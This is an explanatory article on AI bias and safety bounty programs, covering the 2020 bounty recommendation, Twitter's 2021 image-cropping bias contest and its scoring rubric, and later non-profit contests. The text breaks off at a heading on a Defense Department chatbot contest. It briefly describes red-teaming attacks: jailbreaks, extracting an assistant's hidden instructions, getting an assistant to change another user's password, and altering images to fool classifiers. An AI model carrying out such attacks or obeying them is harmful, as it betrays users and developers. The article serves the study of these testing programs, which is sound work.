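# Bias bounties and model safety bounties at AI companies since 2020

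## What a bug bounty is and what was proposed for AI in 2020

A bug bounty is a standing offer by an organization to pay outsiders who privately report a qualifying flaw in its systems. Software companies use bug bounties to find security holes before criminals do. In April 2020, 59 researchers from about thirty organizations, including OpenAI and Google, recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) that AI developers try bounties for two other kinds of problem. A bias bounty pays for showing that an AI system treats groups of people unfairly. A safety bounty pays for showing that an AI system can cause or assist harm, even where no conventional security flaw exists. Both mostly concern model behavior, meaning what a model outputs or does in response to input, rather than flaws in the software and servers around it.

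Companies adopted the recommendation slowly and piecemeal, starting with a one-week contest at Twitter in 2021. The proposal draws on security bug bounties at nearly every point, so this section explains those first.

### How a security bounty works

HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programs for other organizations, lays out the usual sequence in its rules, the *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, last revised in July 2026. A company first publishes a policy, which centers on the scope, the list of systems and kinds of flaw for which the program will pay. Someone who finds a flaw within scope sends the company's security team a report with steps to reproduce the problem or a working demonstration of it. The report stays private at first.

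The next step is triage, which means sorting incoming reports to decide which are valid, new and serious. Newness matters because a program generally pays only the first person to report a given flaw. Most reports seem to fail triage, though the only figures in Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* are the security firm's own. Sophos has paid $599,695 for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions since opening its public program in December 2017. It paid for fewer than one in five submissions, at about $450 each on average, but still had to deal with the other 5,700 or so.

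*AI Bug Bounty*, HackerOne's guide for companies that want outsiders to test an AI system, suggests minimum payments based on severity: $200 for a low-severity flaw, $750 for medium, $2,000 for high and $5,000 for critical, and at least double those sums if the system has already been extensively tested. An attack that gets an AI assistant to change another user's password exposes a critical flaw, while one that extracts the assistant's hidden instructions exposes a low-severity flaw if the instructions contain nothing sensitive. HackerOne's rules let the company decide whether to pay and how much, so bounty hunters do the work before they know what, if anything, they will earn. Red teaming, in which staff, contractors or invited outsiders deliberately try to make a system fail, usually pays people whether or not they find anything.

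The company then fixes the flaw, after which the two sides may publish. This process is called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately and waits to publish until the developer has had time to respond. On HackerOne, the rules for publication depend on a setting the company chooses. By default, either side can request publication once the company has resolved the problem, and the report becomes public within 30 days unless the other side objects. Under a stricter setting, the company must formally agree. If it ignores the request for 180 days despite regular reminders, the researcher may publish anyway, unless the program's policy forbids it. A company can also turn disclosure off entirely, and private programs, which researchers enter by invitation, are confidential by default. A company can therefore run a bounty for years and pay out a lot of money without outsiders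 being able to learn what researchers found.

Companies invite strangers to attack their products partly because, as Sophos explains, their own staff will never catch everything. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical paper on the economics of bug bounty programs, adds that the offer of money draws some hackers away from attacking and gives them part of the work of defense. In its model, more participants can also make a program less attractive to the firm. Researchers gain money, reputation and some legal protection. Testing another organization's systems without permission can be a crime, so many programs include a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and within stated rules. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, point out that such rules regulate the hackers but also bind the company to certain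 actions.

Ellis and Stevens argue in *Bounty Everything* that badly designed bounty programs rely on "a global pool of insecure workers" and can help companies keep shipping unfinished software. If they are right about security bounties, the concern is stronger for bias bounties, which pay less and have no settled rules.

Large technology companies often run their own programs, while smaller firms, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), outsource them to specialized platforms. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are two of the largest. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes them as vendors that sell bounty programs to organizations. A platform publishes the policy and receives the reports, and it can also handle triage, payment and disputes. It also provides a crowd of registered testers that a small company would struggle to gather alone. The Algorithmic Justice League,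 an American non-profit that works on harms from algorithms, has objected that the platforms get their income from the companies and that this biases their decisions in the companies' favor, for instance on whether a report may become public.

HackerOne's rules define a vulnerability as a software bug that would let an attacker do something "in violation of an expressed security policy." Under this definition, an AI hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men has no vulnerability, because there is no attacker and the software may be running as its engineers intended. HackerOne's AI guide lists harmful or biased outputs among the things that AI safety testing covers, but later gives "bias without security impact" as an example of what a company might rule out of scope. OpenAI later excluded model behavior from its security bounty entirely.

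### Two proposals from 2018

The idea of paying for bias reports predates the 2020 proposal. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) traces it to two articles from 2018, which start from quite different complaints.

Elazari Bar On, then a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, wrote the earlier one, *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, which Vice published in May 2018. The article was about the legal risks for people who test algorithms from outside. These auditors often need to create fake accounts or collect data from a website automatically, and American anti-hacking law made both risky. Security researchers had faced the same law and found a way around it without legal reform, because companies that signed up to bounty programs gave permission for the testing and paid for the results. An "Algorithmic Bug Bounty" would extend that contract to auditors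 and to ordinary users who notice something unfair.

Elazari Bar On acknowledged that companies have much less reason to pay for early warning of a biased algorithm than of a data breach, because a biased algorithm usually costs them far less. The article predicted that it would take years, and changes in the law, before a "bias bug" cost as much as a massive breach. In the meantime, it suggested starting with programs that accept reports but pay nothing, or private ones for a handful of invited researchers. The point about incentives seems the most important observation in the early literature, because even a well-designed program cannot give a company a reason to run it.

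Rubinovitz (2018), in a short August post titled *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, proposed that large companies extend their existing bounty programs to bias. Rubinovitz argued that when journalists or users found bias in a released system, the company faced only bad press, and the people affected rarely got enough coverage to win even an apology, or perhaps a fix. As examples of what security bounties paid, the post cited $100 to $1,000 for a typical report on HackerOne, and payouts of $880,000 by Facebook in 2017 and $3 million by Google in 2016.

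Rubinovitz also expected many false reports and recognized that companies dislike hiring staff to sort them, but thought this a modest thing to ask of firms whose business is software that ranks content. That may be too quick, since deciding whether a claim of discrimination is true has little in common with ordering a news feed. If companies did not volunteer, governments could mandate the programs, most easily for software that they use themselves. The hardest question is what counts as bias, and Rubinovitz assumed that each company would decide according to its own values. That makes the proposal easy to adopt, but it also lets the companies under scrutiny set the standard.

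### The recommendation of April 2020

Rubinovitz co-wrote the 2020 report with 58 others, and its section on bounties credits the earlier post. AI companies had published many sets of ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to check whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues therefore looked for ways to support what they called verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence. Four of their ten recommendations concerned institutions: outside auditing, red teaming, bounties, and sharing information about accidents and other incidents.

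A bounty fits this scheme fairly closely. A developer claims that its system has a good property and offers to pay anyone who can show otherwise. A payout means the claim was false or at least too strong. If nobody earns one, the claim gains some support, but how much depends on how many people tried and how skilled they were.

According to the 2020 report, people with no tie to an AI developer had too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems, and no formal process for reporting the ones they found. As a result, broad public scrutiny of AI systems for these problems was rare. Journalists and civil society groups did much of it, and consumers with complaints went to social media. Some problems also took serious work to uncover and would not be noticed during ordinary use of a product. The report's example is the racial bias that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in an algorithm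 that affected millions of patients.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended in 2020 that AI developers "should pilot bias and safety bounties." The recommendation was cautious and did not bind any author's employer. The report notes that, except for the five lead authors, authorship did not imply agreement with everything in it. Part of its case was a conjecture that if companies were more open about possible faults and paid users for raising concerns, users might report to the company directly instead of to the press. The report cited the many millions of dollars paid out in security bounties as "some evidence" for this. The evidence is not very strong, because it shows that people with technical skill will sell security bugs to companies, not that a person treated unfairly by an algorithm would prefer a few hundred dollars to a public correction. The report did grant that going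 to the public is sometimes the right course.

Safety in the report also meant something different from what companies would later pay for. The report's examples were safe exploration, where a system that learns by trial and error avoids doing damage, and robustness to distributional shift, where a system keeps working on data unlike its training data. The section on bounties does not discuss jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce output its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. The report covers deliberate misuse mainly under red teaming.

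The authors listed six issues that anyone setting up such a program would have to settle. They gave each a single line, but the difficulties behind them are considerable:

1. **Pay rates.** A company must set compensation for problems of different scale and severity. In security there is a rough common scale, since taking over an account is plainly worse than reading a harmless setting. It is much less plain whether a grave insult to a few people is worse than a slight disadvantage to millions.
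2. **Judging entries.** A security bug either reproduces or it doesn't. A claim of bias is often statistical, and a single bad output from a model that answers differently each time proves little.
3. **Disclosure.** Problems should come to light in good time. The authors added that a company which receives reports privately needs explicit rules for handling them, or the program gives the public little assurance.
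4. **Reporting interfaces.** The person who runs into bias in a product is often an ordinary user who has never heard of HackerOne. Rubinovitz had weighed a form inside the application, a page on the company's website and an independent marketplace.
5. **Handling fixes.** An engineer can often patch a security hole in a few lines of code. A fault in a model's behavior may come from its training data, and retraining can be slow and can introduce new faults.
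6. **Perverse incentives.** People work on what pays. The authors feared that vaguely specified bounties would draw talent toward the wrong problems.

The 2020 proposal did not claim to have answers, and it acknowledged several limits. The analogy between security bugs and the limitations of AI systems is imperfect, and bounties cannot by themselves ensure that a system is safe, secure or fair. Some properties are hard to discover even with a reward, and there might be too few bounty hunters to provide strong assurances. This last limit is more serious than it may seem, because an unclaimed bounty counts in a developer's favor only if capable people have tried to claim it. The proposal claimed only that bounties might increase the amount of scrutiny over what existed at the time.

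They also noted that security researchers had norms, though no consensus, for handling flaws unknown to the vendor. A common norm gives the vendor a fixed period to respond before the finder goes public. The AI community had nothing comparable. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* still described the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc.

In ordinary security, a company buys a report in order to repair a flaw. Brundage and colleagues argued that an AI bounty might sometimes pay for information about flaws that have no ready fix, because accurate documentation of a system's weaknesses is valuable to its users, and because often no one claims that the system is fully robust. For example, a hospital that knows its diagnostic model does badly on some group of patients can stop using it for them, even if the developer never repairs it.

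The argument is sound but incomplete. A fix benefits the company that pays for it, whereas a warning benefits users, and only if the company passes it on, so a program that pays for information and keeps it secret defeats the purpose. The authors also said that more care is needed when a flawed model is already in widely used products, and that bias may need different treatment from safety problems because the causes and remedies differ.

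Several of the same people returned to the subject in a December 2021 paper in *Science* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* described how bug bounties had helped reconcile software vendors and independent researchers, who began as antagonists. Bounties, together with an agreed delay before publication, had given each side something it wanted. Academics and journalists who exposed harms from AI, the paper said, were still at odds with developers and had little access to the systems they studied. It cited one real case, Twitter's contest of that summer. It did not discuss the six design problems further, but added that bounties do not shift the burden away from developers, who should spend more on finding flaws before release.

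### Design choices for comparing programs

Programs called bounties can have very little in common. In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League published *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, a study by Josh Kenway, Camille François, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. They interviewed people who run security programs, including HackerOne's chief executive and chief technology officer, and listed the choices that anyone running a bounty program has to make. Kucenko and colleagues reproduced the list and used it to compare the bias bounties they could find.

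| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Target | *Voluntary*: reports only about organizations that have agreed to receive them. *Adversarial*: reports about other organizations as well. |
| Compensation | *Non-monetary* rewards; a *bounty* for each new finding in scope; a temporary *contract* that pays regardless of findings; salaried *employment*. |
| Disclosure | *Delayed full*: researchers may publish after a set time without further approval. *Coordinated*: researcher and organization arrange publication between them. *Non-disclosure*: researchers may not publish. |
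| Participation | *Public*, or *private* and by invitation. |
| Management | By a *platform*, by the organization *itself*, or *mixed*. |
| Duration | *Ongoing*, or *time-limited* as in a contest. |
| Scope | From *constrained* (few systems or kinds of flaw) to *expansive* (all of them). |
| Access | From *closed box* (only what the public can see) to *open box* (extra help such as documentation or source code). |

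The security program described above is voluntary, pays bounties and usually runs without an end date. The 2020 proposal for AI was similar. The adversarial option differs because the organization being tested has not asked for reports, so someone else must receive them and pay any bounty. Investigative journalists already work this way without a bounty. Access also affects what a tester can establish. With a closed box, a tester can show that a system treats two groups differently but will often struggle to show why, and the developer may need that explanation to fix the problem.

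In security programs, companies typically hold a right to keep reports secret. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022), which summarizes the study, includes a guarantee of some form of public disclosure among its main recommendations. The study also found that organizations need "digestive systems," people and procedures that can assess a report of harm and act on it, and that most companies had built these for security but not for bias.

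The list distinguishes between ways of paying people but not between the amounts paid. It also omits who decides what counts as a harm, which Rubinovitz had left to each company's values, and whether the company fixes the problems testers find.

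## Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty of 2021

Twitter ran the first known bias bounty from July 30 to August 6, 2021, offering $7,000 in prizes to outsiders who could show that its photo-cropping tool caused harm. Twitter's own researchers had already found the tool biased, and the company had begun to withdraw it. Twitter asked entrants to find harms that its researchers had missed.

### How the cropping tool worked

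From January 2018, Twitter used a machine learning model to choose which part of a photograph to show in timeline previews. The model predicted saliency, meaning how strongly each part of a picture draws the eye. Twitter trained it on three public datasets of where people looked when shown images. The people in such studies are often college students, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*, an account of how the contest came about.

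*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how the software crops a picture. The software divides the picture into a grid of points, and the model gives each point a score. If the scores on the left and right sides nearly match, the software crops around the middle. Otherwise, it finds the highest-scoring point and trims the width or height, keeping that point inside the frame.

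The preview depends only on the highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in score can have a large effect. Suppose two people stand far apart in a photograph and the model scores one face at 0.81 and the other at 0.80. The preview shows the first person and leaves out the second, and it does so every time someone posts that picture. Yee and the other two Twitter researchers called this argmax bias, after the mathematical operation that picks out the largest value.

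### The complaints and Twitter's study

On Friday, September 18, 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the tool favored his face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests over the weekend. One posted an image containing Barack Obama and a white politician, and the preview consistently cut out Obama, as Kayser-Bril recounts in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, an article for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch.

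One user pointed out at the time that single examples like these could not show a general pattern. Another user ran 92 comparisons with a standard set of face photographs on a plain white background, and in that test the tool favored Black faces.

Twitter's researchers ran a much larger test using photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records gender and ethnic group. They sorted the photographs into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pairing of groups, they drew one photograph from each at random, joined the two side by side and noted which one contained the point the model scored highest. They did this 10,000 times per pairing. An unbiased model would pick each group about half the time. Twitter's model picked white women over Black men 63.5 percent of the time, plus or minus one percentage point. Overall, it strongly favored women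 over men and, more weakly, white people over Black people.

Yee and colleagues suspected that contrast explained part of this, because most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. When the model scored each photograph separately, it favored Black men over white men, the reverse of the earlier result, but still favored women. The user's result on a white background is consistent with this explanation. The researchers called the explanation speculative and said it would not excuse the disparity.

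Users had also complained that the tool centered previews on women's bodies. The researchers checked 100 photographs of each gender, chosen to be likely to show the full body, and found that at most three crops per gender missed the head. Those crops centered on details such as the number on a sports jersey. The sample was small, and the researchers described the result as preliminary.

The study concluded that equal cropping rates would not have solved the problem, because people would still have had no say in how the software presented them. It recommended that Twitter drop saliency-based cropping and give users more control. Twitter published the study in May 2021, eight months after the complaints, and began showing photographs of standard proportions uncropped on the main timeline of its mobile app. In September a spokesperson told Tech Brew that Twitter was still removing the cropping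 elsewhere, including on its website.

### Setting up the contest

Rumman Chowdhury, who directed Twitter's machine learning ethics team, had thought of a bias contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. In June 2021 an email invited proposals for that August's conference, which left about four weeks to plan and run the event. Chowdhury got approval from the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, and then from the chief executive, Jack Dorsey. Some people at the company worried about giving away trade secrets, but Twitter had already published the cropping code, which made this concern easier to answer.

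Twitter opened the contest to anyone with an account on HackerOne, the bounty platform (Twitter, 2021). The company described the contest as a one-off, separate from its standing security bounty, and said it would close any bias reports sent to the security program as "Not Applicable."

Entrants received the saliency model and the code that turned its scores into a crop. They could run any picture through the model and see a map of the scores, the highest score and the resulting preview. Twitter encouraged entrants to build on its study but required a substantial new contribution. According to Kucenko and colleagues, each entry needed a written account of the harm, the evidence and the methods, plus the code and data for judges to reproduce the result. Entrants could publish their findings after a set time without asking Twitter's permission, which is more than many security programs allow.

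Four judges decided the prizes: Ariel Herbert-Voss, an OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2020 recommendation; Matt Mitchell of the Ford Foundation; Patrick Hall of an AI-focused law firm; and Peiter Zatko, then Twitter's head of security.

### The scoring rubric

Chowdhury said the rubric was the hardest part to build. Researchers had written plenty about kinds of harm, but she found very little that broke them into items and gave each a value. The 2020 proposal had listed how to judge entries as an unsolved problem, and Twitter's team had a few weeks to find a solution.

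The rubric first separated unintentional from intentional harms and gave more points to unintentional ones. Unintentional harms arise from ordinary pictures, such as when the tool repeatedly leaves older people out of group photographs, while intentional harms require someone to doctor a picture to make the tool malfunction. Within both classes, denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more points than psychological, economic or reputational harm.

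Multipliers then raised the base score. One covered damage, which included the severity of the harm and whether it involved more than one aspect of identity, such as both race and disability. Others covered the number of users affected and the likelihood of the harm. For intentional harms, the rubric replaced likelihood with exploitability, which was higher when an attack took less skill and effort. Entries also scored higher for a well-argued justification, a clear demonstration and creativity.

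Twitter announced the winners but not their scores, so any worked example has to be illustrative. The values below come mostly from the self-assessment in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, an entry by Verő, a computer scientist at Cambridge. Verő added the multipliers and multiplied the base points by the sum.

A hypothetical entrant shows that the tool tends to crop out people wearing glasses and claims one harm, under-representation, for 20 points. If an identical study found an equally strong effect for people wearing cochlear implants, only the number of people affected would change. Verő used 1.3 for a harm that could reach all users, and this example assumes 1.0 for the small group.

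| Item | Glasses | Cochlear implants |
|---|---|---|
| Base points for under-representation | 20 | 20 |
| Damage | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Affected users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Likelihood | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Justification | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum of multipliers | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| **Illustrative score** | **126** | **120** |

The second entry scores about 5 percent lower. If the judges multiplied the factors instead of adding them, it would score 23 percent lower. Its likelihood score would probably be lower too, since fewer photographs include someone with a cochlear implant. In a contest with five prizes, a few points can decide whether an entry wins one.

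Sasha Costanza-Chock, research director at the Algorithmic Justice League, told Tech Brew at the time that the worst harms often fall on small groups, and that the scoring would discourage work on bias against trans people like themselves. Costanza-Chock otherwise thought the criteria were thoughtful, and praised the extra points for explaining why a bias harms a community and for covering more than one marginalized group.

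Each additional type of harm also adds to the base score, at least as Verő applied the scoring. If the entrant with the cochlear implant study also claimed reputational harm, worth 8 points, the score would rise from 120 to 168 and overtake the study of glasses. Claiming a second type of harm would therefore affect the score far more than the number of people who suffer the first.

### The entries and the winners

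Twitter had received eight entries when Jutta Williams, a product lead on its ethics team, went to sleep a few hours before the deadline, and four times as many by morning. Kayser-Bril puts the total at more than 30, from individuals and teams, including a high school student. The ethics team had less than 48 hours to read and grade the entries before the judges took over.

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500. Kulynych used a second computer-vision model to generate realistic faces, varied their features, and compared how the cropping model scored the different versions. This avoided a weakness of Twitter's own study, where photographs of two celebrities also differed in lighting, pose and background. Twitter's model gave higher scores to faces that looked slim, young and stereotypically feminine, with smooth skin that was light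 or warm-toned.

HALT AI, a company, took second place and $1,000 for finding that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photographs. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) adds that the crop sometimes left out people in wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad, an engineer and human rights researcher, won third place and $500 for showing that the model favored memes with English text over those with text in Arabic script.

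Two special prizes paid $1,000 each, twice as much as third place. Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, won the prize for most innovative entry by showing that the model preferred emoji with lighter skin. An anonymous entrant won the prize for most generalizable entry by showing that a simple border around a picture could keep the tool from cropping it. The border result shows little about whether the tool treats groups unfairly, but although the contest was called a bias bounty, its rubric also covered deliberate manipulation.

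The organizers also disagreed with some of their rubric's results. Members of the ethics team felt strongly that some entries deserved recognition despite scoring too low for a prize, so they created an honorable mentions category on the spot. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* lists cash awards only for the five main prizes.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, a post by two of the organizers, reported that entries covered groups absent from the company's study, including veterans, religious groups, people with disabilities and the elderly. Several entrants independently found similar harms, which makes those findings more credible. The organizers concluded that many of the biases probably came from the eye-tracking datasets used in training. Those datasets are public, so other companies' products could have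 the same faults.

Kulynych told The Next Web that a week had not been enough time for rigor, but thought the speed could be a strength, since an early warning with weak proof might get harmful software examined years sooner than a finished academic study would. The argument is persuasive as long as somebody does the follow-up work. Kulynych also pointed out that many harms come from a system's design rather than from a mistake. A company whose software spreads clickbait to keep people reading may see nothing to fix.

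### An entry that won no prize

Verő tested whether the tool treated rich and poor households differently, using Dollar Street, a collection of about 32,000 photographs of household objects and rooms from homes in 50 countries, each labeled with the family's income. For each type of object, Verő took the poorest and richest quarters of the photographs, labeled them cheap and expensive, and paired them at random using Twitter's method. Verő had time to test 31 of the 1,046 object types.

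Verő expected the tool to favor richer homes, but the results were mixed. It tended to choose the poorer home in pictures of ceilings, floors and walls, and the richer one in pictures of soap, spices, toothpaste and books. After looking at the score maps, Verő suggested that the model gave high scores to clutter, shiny surfaces and logos. Poorer homes had more cluttered rooms, while richer ones had fuller shelves and more branded goods. A set of previews could therefore emphasize the mess in poor people's homes and leave out their possessions.

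The harm is less certain than Verő's self-assessment implies. Verő claimed stereotyping, erasure, under-representation and reputational harm, scored the entry at 63 base points and 396.9 in total, and estimated that the harm occurred daily on Twitter. But the test joined photographs of two different homes, and ordinary users seldom post a photograph of a poor family's floor next to one of a rich family's. Verő described the findings in the entry as promising but preliminary.

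Even so, Twitter gained a question its study had not addressed, a new source of test images, and working code that others could reuse. Verő received no prize money. Unlike a standing bounty, the contest paid five winners regardless of how many valid findings it received, so Twitter could predict the cost, but entrants risked submitting valid findings without being paid.

### Criticism of the contest

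The critics' most basic complaint was that Twitter had picked an easy target. The Algorithmic Justice League argued, in a chapter on the contest in its study of bug bounties, that the cropping tool carried little risk for the company. According to Kucenko and colleagues' summary of the chapter, users had already exposed the bias, Twitter had published its own study and partly retired the tool, and the code was public. Kayser-Bril called the tool "a relatively unimportant algorithm" that people could already test, if clumsily, by posting pictures from a dummy account. Opening the systems that rank posts or match users to advertisements would have been much more significant.

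Twitter did not answer AlgorithmWatch's questions, but the worries about trade secrets suggest that a more important system might never have been approved. Twitter also said it was examining its other algorithms. That October it published research showing that its ranked timeline amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied. This subject was more sensitive than cropping, but Twitter's own staff did the research, and the company did not offer outsiders a bounty for it.

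The prize money drew almost as much criticism. Kayser-Bril estimated that $7,000 was about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and that roughly 25 participants received nothing. At the awards ceremony, Kendra Clarke, a member of the ethics team, said of the biases entrants had found, "It would have taken us a year." If that was roughly right, Twitter paid very little for a large amount of work.

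Kayser-Bril's comparison with security is weaker. The article gives the average payout for a security bug as over $10,000, far above Sophos' average. Twitter's prize pool comes to a little over $200 per entry, while Sophos has paid about $85 per submission, including rejected ones. Twitter's entrants may still have been paid less relative to the work involved, because each had to supply a study with methods, data and code.

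Chowdhury argued that people had done this work for years without any reward, so paying some of them was an improvement. The Algorithmic Justice League pointed out that the contest gave neither money nor recognition to the people who had first raised the alarm. Madland and other users had supplied the idea, the evidence and the public pressure in September 2020, but they could not be paid through a contest for new findings.

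Paola Lopez, a mathematician who studies bias in algorithms, objected to the limits on access. Entrants could see what the model did with a picture, but not clearly why. In Lopez's view, this let Twitter claim transparency without giving "meaningful access to the inner workings" of the tool. Kucenko and colleagues, however, classify the contest as open box because Twitter supplied extra technical material. Kayser-Bril found the tool well documented and easy to run.

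These judgments are compatible. Anyone could run thousands of controlled tests, far more than users of most commercial systems can, and the winning entries depended on this. Finding the cause was much harder. Even the organizers, who had full access, said only that the results suggested the training data was to blame.

The format also favored people who could write code, since every entry had to include it. The Algorithmic Justice League warned in its general findings against excluding community advocates and people from outside computer science. Twitter partly addressed this concern by giving credit for qualitative arguments, and it reported that some successful entrants had no machine learning expertise. Still, most of the named winners had technical backgrounds.

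The League wanted clearer definitions in the rubric, reasons for its weights, and the winners' scores. The organizers explained that the rubric had to be concrete enough to compare entries yet broad enough to allow for unexpected harms. That is a fair defense of a rough first version, but it does not explain why they withheld the scores. Twitter was encouraging other organizations to adopt the rubric, and without the scores they would have had to guess how the judges applied it.

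Lopez also argued that Twitter turned the discussion of bias to its own advantage by studying the bias, removing the tool and then hosting a contest. Lopez saw users' complaints as a form of resistance to the company's power, and called Twitter's response "counter-resistance." Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* is evidence for this claim, since it held the company up as an example to its competitors. But the contest also produced hostile coverage, including an NBC News headline that called the algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic, and a company that only wanted to protect its image could have stayed quiet. In a Weizenbaum Institute interview, *Addressing the power struggles of combating algorithmic bias* (2023), Lopez was more generous to the staff, saying that they had surely done their best within their means and the corporate logic around them.

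### What happened afterwards

By November 2021 Twitter had announced that it would stop cropping photographs in previews. The contest deserves little credit for this, because Twitter's ethics team had recommended the change before the contest began and the withdrawal was already under way. Twitter paid mainly for information about a system it was abandoning. According to the 2020 proposal, such information could be worth buying even without a fix, and in this case the public could read it.

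The organizers said Twitter would use the rubric internally when assessing the risks of its models. Chowdhury hoped to make the contest a permanent program, but told Tech Brew that this would take a lot of investment. Platformer warned that teams like Chowdhury's are fragile, because executives who welcome their findings one year may cut or reorganize the teams the next.

The warning proved correct. In May 2023 Lopez told the Weizenbaum Institute that the ethics team "has been disassembled" and that the company no longer seemed concerned with ethics since Elon Musk had become chief executive. When Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024, they found no second public one at Twitter, since renamed X, and no other company that had run one on its own AI tool. By then some of the organizers had taken the format to non-profit organizations.

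## Bias bounties run by non-profits and the US Defense Department

Non-profits, the US Defense Department and the security platform Bugcrowd ran most of the known bias bounties after Twitter's contest. The public contests all offered more prize money than Twitter had, but most asked entrants to build a model or analyze a dataset rather than find bias in a product that people use.

### The 2025 survey

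In October 2025, Kucenko and colleagues published what they believed was the first survey of bias bounties. They counted any program that offered outsiders money for identifying and reporting bias in AI. In one week of November 2024, they screened all 216 results of a Google search and the first 100 of about 1,200 results in Google Scholar. Two other academic databases returned nothing. They found five programs and five research publications. American organizations ran all five programs as time-limited contests.

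Twitter was the only company they found that had run a bias bounty on its own AI tool. The market research firm Forrester had predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties or something similar in 2022, and official guidance in Britain and the United States recommended the idea.

One researcher did the survey's searching and decided what to include. Only records in English counted, which may be why every program in the survey was American. The finding about companies holds only up to November 2024, almost a year before the survey came out. Bugcrowd sells private bias bounties, so a company could also have paid for one without announcing it, and a web search would not have found it.

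In another way the count is generous. Only some of the programs asked entrants to do what the survey's definition describes.

| Program | What entrants did | Prize money | What entrants could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Built a model that labels faces | $16,000 | A dataset made for the contest |
| Defense Department, 2024 | Looked for biased answers from a chatbot | $24,000 | A chat window |
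| Bugcrowd, from 2024 | Look for bias in a customer's language model | Customer decides | Customer decides |
| Humane Intelligence, from 2024 | Mostly analyzed data or built models | About $10,000 per contest | Datasets |

### Contests that paid for models and data analysis

Some of the people behind Twitter's contest later founded Bias Buccaneers. In OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*, an entry in a collection of public-sector innovations, the group describes itself as the first non-profit organization for bias bounties. It says its long-term aim is to create expertise, standards and "verifiable talent." Its 2022 contest gave entrants 15,000 computer-generated faces, only some of them labeled, and about six weeks to build a model that would label each face by skin tone, perceived gender and age group.

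The scoring covered overall accuracy, how much accuracy differed between groups, how the model handled noisy images and how efficiently the code ran. The top three places paid $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000, and the best model trained without labels earned another $4,000. The second criterion penalized bias, so a model that labeled light-skinned faces more accurately than dark-skinned ones would lose points. Entrants therefore had to build a fair model rather than expose an unfair one. A good face labeler could help an auditor check whether a collection of photographs leaves out older or darker-skinned people.

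It is hard to judge how well the contest worked. Kucenko and colleagues found no announcement of winners and no second contest, and the group's website was down when they looked.

In 2024 Humane Intelligence, a non-profit led by Rumman Chowdhury, announced ten bias bounty contests for the coming year, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The first opened in May and reused data from a 2023 event at DEF CON where visitors had tried to make chatbots misbehave. It covered factual errors, bias and misleading answers, at three levels of difficulty.

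Beginners looked for gaps in the data, proposed new categories to fill them, and wrote five prompts per category that got a model to produce harmful output. This was the part of the contest most like bug hunting. Intermediate entrants generated artificial data to fill the gaps, and advanced entrants built a model to estimate how likely a prompt was to cause a bad answer. In each subject, the winner received $800 at the beginner level, $1,000 at the intermediate level and $1,500 at the advanced level.

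Later contests moved further from the original idea of a bias bounty. In the second, held with the counterterrorism company Revontulet, entrants had to build software that recognizes extremist propaganda in images, and at the advanced level they had to alter images to fool such software. The third, held with the Indian Forest Service, was about where to plant trees. Beginners identified the factors that make a site suitable, and intermediate entrants built a tool to recommend sites. A separate track for essays on bias and fairness in such recommendations seems to be the only part of the third contest that dealt with bias directly.

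These projects provide little evidence about whether outsiders will find bias in commercial AI systems if paid to, though all of them may have been worthwhile. Humane Intelligence could not give outsiders access to products it did not own, so it mostly used datasets.

The winners also had much the same backgrounds as before. Kucenko and colleagues looked them up and found mainly engineering, data science and other quantitative fields, although the forestry contest also had a winner from ecology. They thought the beginner levels were a step in the right direction, and recommended training materials and lower technical requirements for people affected by biased systems.

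The series continued in 2025 with a set of accessibility challenges, split into a data track and a design track, that ran from October 6 to November 7, according to Humane Intelligence's *Insights* page. Humane Intelligence says the last bounty it hosted itself closed in November. Its *Programs and services* page set out a plan to move the contests in 2026 to Zindi, a platform for data science competitions, which would standardize how participants are screened and entries are scored. The organization expected the move to cut costs and attract more people without advanced degrees, and it planned to publish more of the results under open licenses.

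The emphasis on cost is understandable after the rush to grade Twitter's entries. But a platform cannot automatically score an argument that a product harms people, as it can a model's accuracy. The move to automatic scoring will probably make the contests cheaper to run and more like ordinary data science competitions.

### The Defense Department's chatbot contest

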